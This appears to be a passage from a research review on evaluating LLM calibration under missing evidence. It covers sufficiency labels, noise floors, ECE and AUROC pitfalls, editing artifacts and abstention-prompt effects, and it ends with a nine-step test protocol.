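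Scores also depend on the choice of documents, and differences between documents explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, found 18% of the passages in biomedical articles and 68% in articles about cars. Qwen3-235B scored low on Chinese history because a provider's content filter interfered, not because of how it searched.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking the model about the specific list the test uses, for example "what share of this article's passages do you have?" Some tasks have a closed list by design. The Alvarado score has eight findings, and a MuSiQue question has a fixed number of supporting paragraphs. But a model that judges completeness well on a closed task may still do badly on an open one.

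For open tasks, two people can estimate the total number of items by drawing up lists independently. If one lists 40 items, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both, the second person found 60% of the first person's items. If the second person's 30 items are also 60% of all the items, there are about 50, and the two lists together contain 46 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same things, which is likely if they had the same training.

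### The facts are present, or the model succeeds

A test also needs a rule for labelling evidence as sufficient. One common rule is that the needed facts are present, and another is that the model answers correctly. These rules can give very different results. Li and colleagues used hospital data in which each patient appears in six evidence states, only one of which includes every section of the record. Qwen3.5-9B, choosing among four diagnoses, still had a mean success rate of 0.81 over all the states of the test patients.

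Suppose a model reports 81% confidence in every state. If its confidence is compared with how often it succeeds, it is calibrated on average. If a strict label counts a state as sufficient only when every section is present, one state in six is sufficient, and the same model is overconfident by 64 percentage points. Even the fullest state leaves out microbiology results, because they arrive after doctors have to decide.

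Guessing explains only a little of the 0.81. If the model knew the answer in a share $k$ of cases and picked at random among $M$ options in the rest, its success rate would be

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{M}$$

With four options and a success rate of 0.81, $k$ is about 0.75, so the patient's history and any other sections present must often be enough to identify the disease. With two options, the same success rate would give a $k$ of only 0.62, so yes/no questions are a poor choice for this kind of test.

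Memorised answers raise success in the same way. The usual check is to ask each question without evidence, which measures guessing and memory together. It misses some cases. Joren and colleagues excluded questions that the models could answer without documents, and still found many correct answers from insufficient documents.

Labels of whether context is sufficient can also be wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with sufficient context and 20% of the time without it, and the two cases are equally common. If an automatic rater mislabels 7% of each, as Joren and colleagues' rater did on difficult cases, the measured rates would be about 76% and 24%. The model's accuracy would then seem to depend on having sufficient context slightly less than it does.

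People disagree with the labels more often when an edit is supposed to make a question unanswerable. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini remove key details from medical exam questions. Annotators checked a sample of the edited questions and thought abstaining was appropriate for only 77.55% of them. If a test counted every answer to these questions as a failure, a model that abstained exactly when the annotators thought it should would score about 78%.

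On the same sample, annotators agreed with 71.43% of the model's abstentions (its precision), and the model abstained on 13.16% of the questions where they thought it should (its recall). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But random abstention would have a precision of about 78%, so the result is no evidence that the model chose the right questions. The sample may also be tiny, since all three percentages fit a set of 49 questions in which abstention was appropriate for 38 and the model abstained on 7, including 5 of those 38.

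The annotators also rated how important the missing detail was, from 1 to 3. When they rated it 2 or 3, they said the model should abstain more than 90% of the time. Keeping only those questions would remove many of the doubtful labels.

The right rule depends on the purpose. A system that decides whether to act on an answer needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. But a hospital that requires a scan before surgery needs to know whether the scan is there, no matter how well the model guesses without it.

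### The share of incomplete questions

ECE depends on how many of the test questions are incomplete. Suppose a model is right on 90% of complete questions and 10% of incomplete ones, and states 80% confidence in every answer:

| Share of questions that are incomplete | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10, underconfident |
| One in eight | 0.80 | 0 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.30, overconfident |
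| All | 0.10 | 0.70, overconfident |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher could reach almost any conclusion about its calibration by choosing the mix of questions, so an ECE is weak evidence of calibration in real use unless context is missing about as often there as in the test.

Thresholds have the same weakness. When Alves and Vermeersch accepted every answer that their trained classifier scored at 0.5 or higher, 95% of the accepted answers were right. On six new question sets, the underlying model's accuracy was 65% instead of 81%, and 88% of the accepted answers were right. The classifier's scores had also shifted, and their data are not enough to separate the two causes.

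A test made up only of incomplete questions has a more basic flaw, because a model that always replies "insufficient" gets a perfect score. Adding complete questions makes it possible to detect such a model. One simple measure is the abstention rate on incomplete questions minus the rate on complete ones, which for this model is 100% − 100% = 0.

Each incomplete question should be paired with its original, complete version. If the complete questions come from another source, a model may tell the two groups apart by subject, length or difficulty. The two questions in a pair differ only in the removed information and any traces of the editing.

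Researchers should also report scores for complete and incomplete questions separately. The Brier score of a mixed set is the weighted average of the scores on its parts, so readers can work it out for any mix. In the example, the scores are 0.10 on complete questions and 0.58 on incomplete ones, which gives 0.148 if a tenth of the questions are incomplete and 0.34 if half are. This doesn't work for ECE, because overconfidence on one part can cancel underconfidence on the other. The separate ECEs of 0.10 and 0.70 average 0.40, but the ECE of an even mix is 0.30.

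### Noise in the success rate

When the label is a success rate, researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of answers. If the true rate is $p$, the share of correct answers among $K$ independent samples, $\hat p$, has a variance of $p(1-p)/K$. The expected squared error of a confidence $c$ against that estimate is therefore

$$E\bigl[(c-\hat p)^2\bigr] = (c-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The last term remains even if the confidence is exactly right. With $p = 0.5$ and $K = 10$ answers per state, a perfect forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.25/10 = 0.025. The score would be 0.25 with one answer per state and 0.005 with 50.

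Researchers don't know $p$, but they can estimate the floor without bias by averaging $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(K-1)$ over the evidence states. Li and colleagues did this for their three datasets and got 0.003, 0.008 and 0.007. The Brier scores of their trained estimator, averaged over four models, were 0.092, 0.111 and 0.097, so very little of its error was noise.

Noise matters much more for single cases. If a model's true success rate on a case is 0.5, the rate measured from ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.16, and the difference between two such rates has a standard deviation of 0.22. If the model gets four of ten answers right before a scan is added and six afterwards, the scan may have made no difference.

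Selecting cases by their results adds another error. A state with a true success rate of 0.1 will produce ten wrong answers out of ten about 35% of the time. A researcher who picks the states where every answer was wrong, then scores confidence against those same answers, will exaggerate overconfidence. Scoring against a fresh set of answers avoids this.

### Scores that pool different questions

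AUROC over a whole test set compares each right answer with every wrong answer, including wrong answers to other questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with complete evidence and wrongly with incomplete evidence. That makes 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, but only 100 of them compare two versions of the same question. In ordinary test sets, where some questions are much harder than others, a model can get a good AUROC by being less confident on the harder questions. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard question, AUROC was 0.70 even though confidence did not change with the evidence.

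Li and colleagues' change correlation looks only within questions. For every two states $s$ and $t$ of one question, where $t$ has more evidence, it compares the change in confidence with the change in success:

$$\rho_\Delta = \text{Corr}\bigl(c_t - c_s,\ \hat p_t - \hat p_s\bigr)$$

Correlation ignores the average change, so raising confidence by the same amount whenever evidence is added does not improve the correlation. The example below has three questions, each with one piece of evidence added. The mean error is the average absolute difference between the change in confidence and the change in success.

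| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Change correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in success | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0 | | |
| Score that never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.30 |
| Score that always rises by 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | undefined | 0.30 |
| Score that moves half as far as success | +0.4 | +0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

The last score has a perfect correlation even though its changes are only half as large as they should be, so the correlation should be reported with a measure of the size of the changes. Mean error is not enough alone either, because a score that barely moves has a low error when success barely changes. Kimi K2.6's success on the hospital cases changed by at most 0.1 in about three-quarters of the pairs. Its stated confidence had a slightly lower mean error than the trained estimator (0.182 against 0.188) but a much lower change correlation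 (0.25 against 0.47).

Sampling noise also limits how high the correlation can be. If the true changes in success have a variance of $V$ and the noise in their estimates has a variance of $v$, a perfect forecaster's expected correlation is about $\sqrt{V/(V+v)}$. With ten answers per state and success rates near 0.5, $v$ is about 0.05. The expected correlation is then about 0.80 if the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.56 if their standard deviation is 0.15. A change correlation of 0.5 may therefore be poor on one dataset and close to the limit on another.

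Pooling datasets can mislead in the same way as pooling questions. Nearly all of Alves and Vermeersch's questions came from SQuAD, and over the full set their trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for asking the model in a separate call to judge its answer. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, the classifier had 0.62 and the separate call 0.66, with intervals too wide to show which was better. Averaging the results of separate datasets keeps the largest one from determining the overall score.

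### Errors from binning

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts every gap as positive. If a model's confidences are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected ECE using ten bins is about 0.10 for 100 answers, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. Splitting a test into complete and incomplete versions leaves fewer answers in each part, which increases this bias.

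Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more opposite errors cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate has to account for both problems. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that, for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value without some assumption about the data.

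Some recent methods use the data to choose the bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, do without bins. They fit a correction to part of the data, then use it on the remaining answers only to guess whether each confidence is too low or too high. For the ordinary absolute gap, the estimate is

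$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(y_i - c_i)$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the correction would raise the confidence, −1 if it would lower it and 0 if it would leave it alone. If ten held-out answers have a confidence of 0.9, six are right, and the correction would lower them all, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A wrong guess about the direction lowers the estimate, so on average it can't exceed the true error. The same method gives separate figures for overconfidence and underconfidence.

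Berta and colleagues tested the method on data whose true calibration error they knew. Most methods that fitted and scored on the same answers overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. But ordinary ECE with 15 bins of equal size was about as accurate overall as the standard V-ECE. The test used classifiers for tabular data, whose median calibration error was only 0.012. A bias of 0.03 would be more than twice that size, but it matters little when a model is overconfident by 0.30.

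A simpler safeguard, which works for any set of bins, is to keep the model's confidences, repeatedly draw random outcomes as if every confidence were correct, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) each time. If the real ECE falls within the range of the simulated ones, the test hasn't shown any miscalibration.

### Cues that give away the edited questions

Removing a fact can leave traces, such as a shorter text, an abrupt sentence or a reference to a result that is no longer there. A model that has learned to spot these traces can do well on the test without judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Similarly, a classifier that used only the words in a question did well on SelfAware.

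MuSiQue guards against this by replacing withheld paragraphs with unhelpful ones, and Li and colleagues also shuffled the paragraphs. They kept all versions of a question together in either the training or the test data, so an estimator couldn't succeed by remembering a question. Kim and colleagues left out groups of articles with nearly identical layouts, such as those on hurricanes and highways, because a model could name the missing sections from the usual template.

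The hospital cases had no such padding, so the sections present were visible, and an estimator might learn only that cases with imaging are usually solvable. To check for this, Li and colleagues measured the correlation between confidence and success among states with the same sections present. It was 0.14 to 0.39 before training and 0.45 to 0.50 after, so the estimators had learned something about individual patients. On MuSiQue, the same correlation reached only 0.22 to 0.26 after training, although the change correlation was 0.61 to 0.72. The estimators there seem to rely mostly on recognising which kind of paragraph is missing, a useful skill that may not help with questions built differently.

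Another control is to edit the complete versions too, by removing a detail that doesn't affect the answer. If confidence drops as much after this edit as after one that removes necessary information, the model is reacting to the editing.

### Prompts that hint at the gap

Including an "insufficient information" option alerts the model that information may be missing, and can also lead it to choose that option when nothing is missing. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems in which the stated facts settled whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. One model's output described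 the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, from which Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions came from a bias, not from inability. This is only partly convincing, because with two answers to choose from, the guessing formula puts $k$ at about 0.32, so the models may have known roughly a third of the answers and guessed the rest. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a review, as in the earlier examples, abstaining is the right choice at 66% accuracy.

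The effect also depends on the type of question. The same models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time on multiple-choice medical questions with nothing missing. They chose it far more often on logic problems that the facts left open than on the other logic problems, so the option did not make them abstain indiscriminately.

To separate the effect of missing details from the effect of offering an option to abstain, a test needs complete and edited versions of each question, each with and without that option. Machcha and colleagues used this design with several models and two sets of medical questions. They measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which here gives a list of likely options, so a longer list means more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain generally lengthened the list more than removing key details did. Some of that increase may occur because the list has one more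 possible member. Even so, comparing only complete questions without the option to edited questions with it would have made the models seem to notice missing details when they were largely reacting to the option.

Researchers must also choose how to word the option that lets a model pick none of the listed answers. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions with "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance". The first rejects the listed answers, the second admits ignorance and the third asks for help, so a model could reasonably choose one and not another for the same question.

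### A protocol for a sound test

The steps below test whether a model's confidence responds to missing evidence. With 200 questions, five versions of each and 20 answers per version, the test would need 20,000 short answers for each prompt.

1. Write down what counts as complete, and whether "sufficient" means that the facts are present or that the model succeeds. For open tasks, have two people list the relevant facts independently.
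2. Prepare five versions of each question: complete, without the decisive fact, without a less important fact, without an irrelevant detail, and with no evidence at all.
3. Have people who don't know the intended labels judge whether each version can be answered. Set aside the questions on which they disagree.
4. Train a simple classifier on the words and length of the texts. If it can pick out the versions without the decisive fact, rewrite them.
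5. Ask for an answer and a confidence with no mention of missing information. Repeat with an option to abstain on every version, including the complete one.
6. Sample at least 20 answers per version, which keeps the noise floor at or below 0.0125. Use separate samples to select questions and to score them.
7. Report mean confidence, success rate and Brier score for each version, with the noise floor beside the Brier score. If ECE is included, give the binning and the ECE that chance alone would produce.
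8. Report the change correlation and the mean error of the changes. Compute intervals by resampling whole questions, because versions of the same question are not independent.
9. Repeat the test on a dataset with a different kind of gap before claiming that the model can detect missing information in general.
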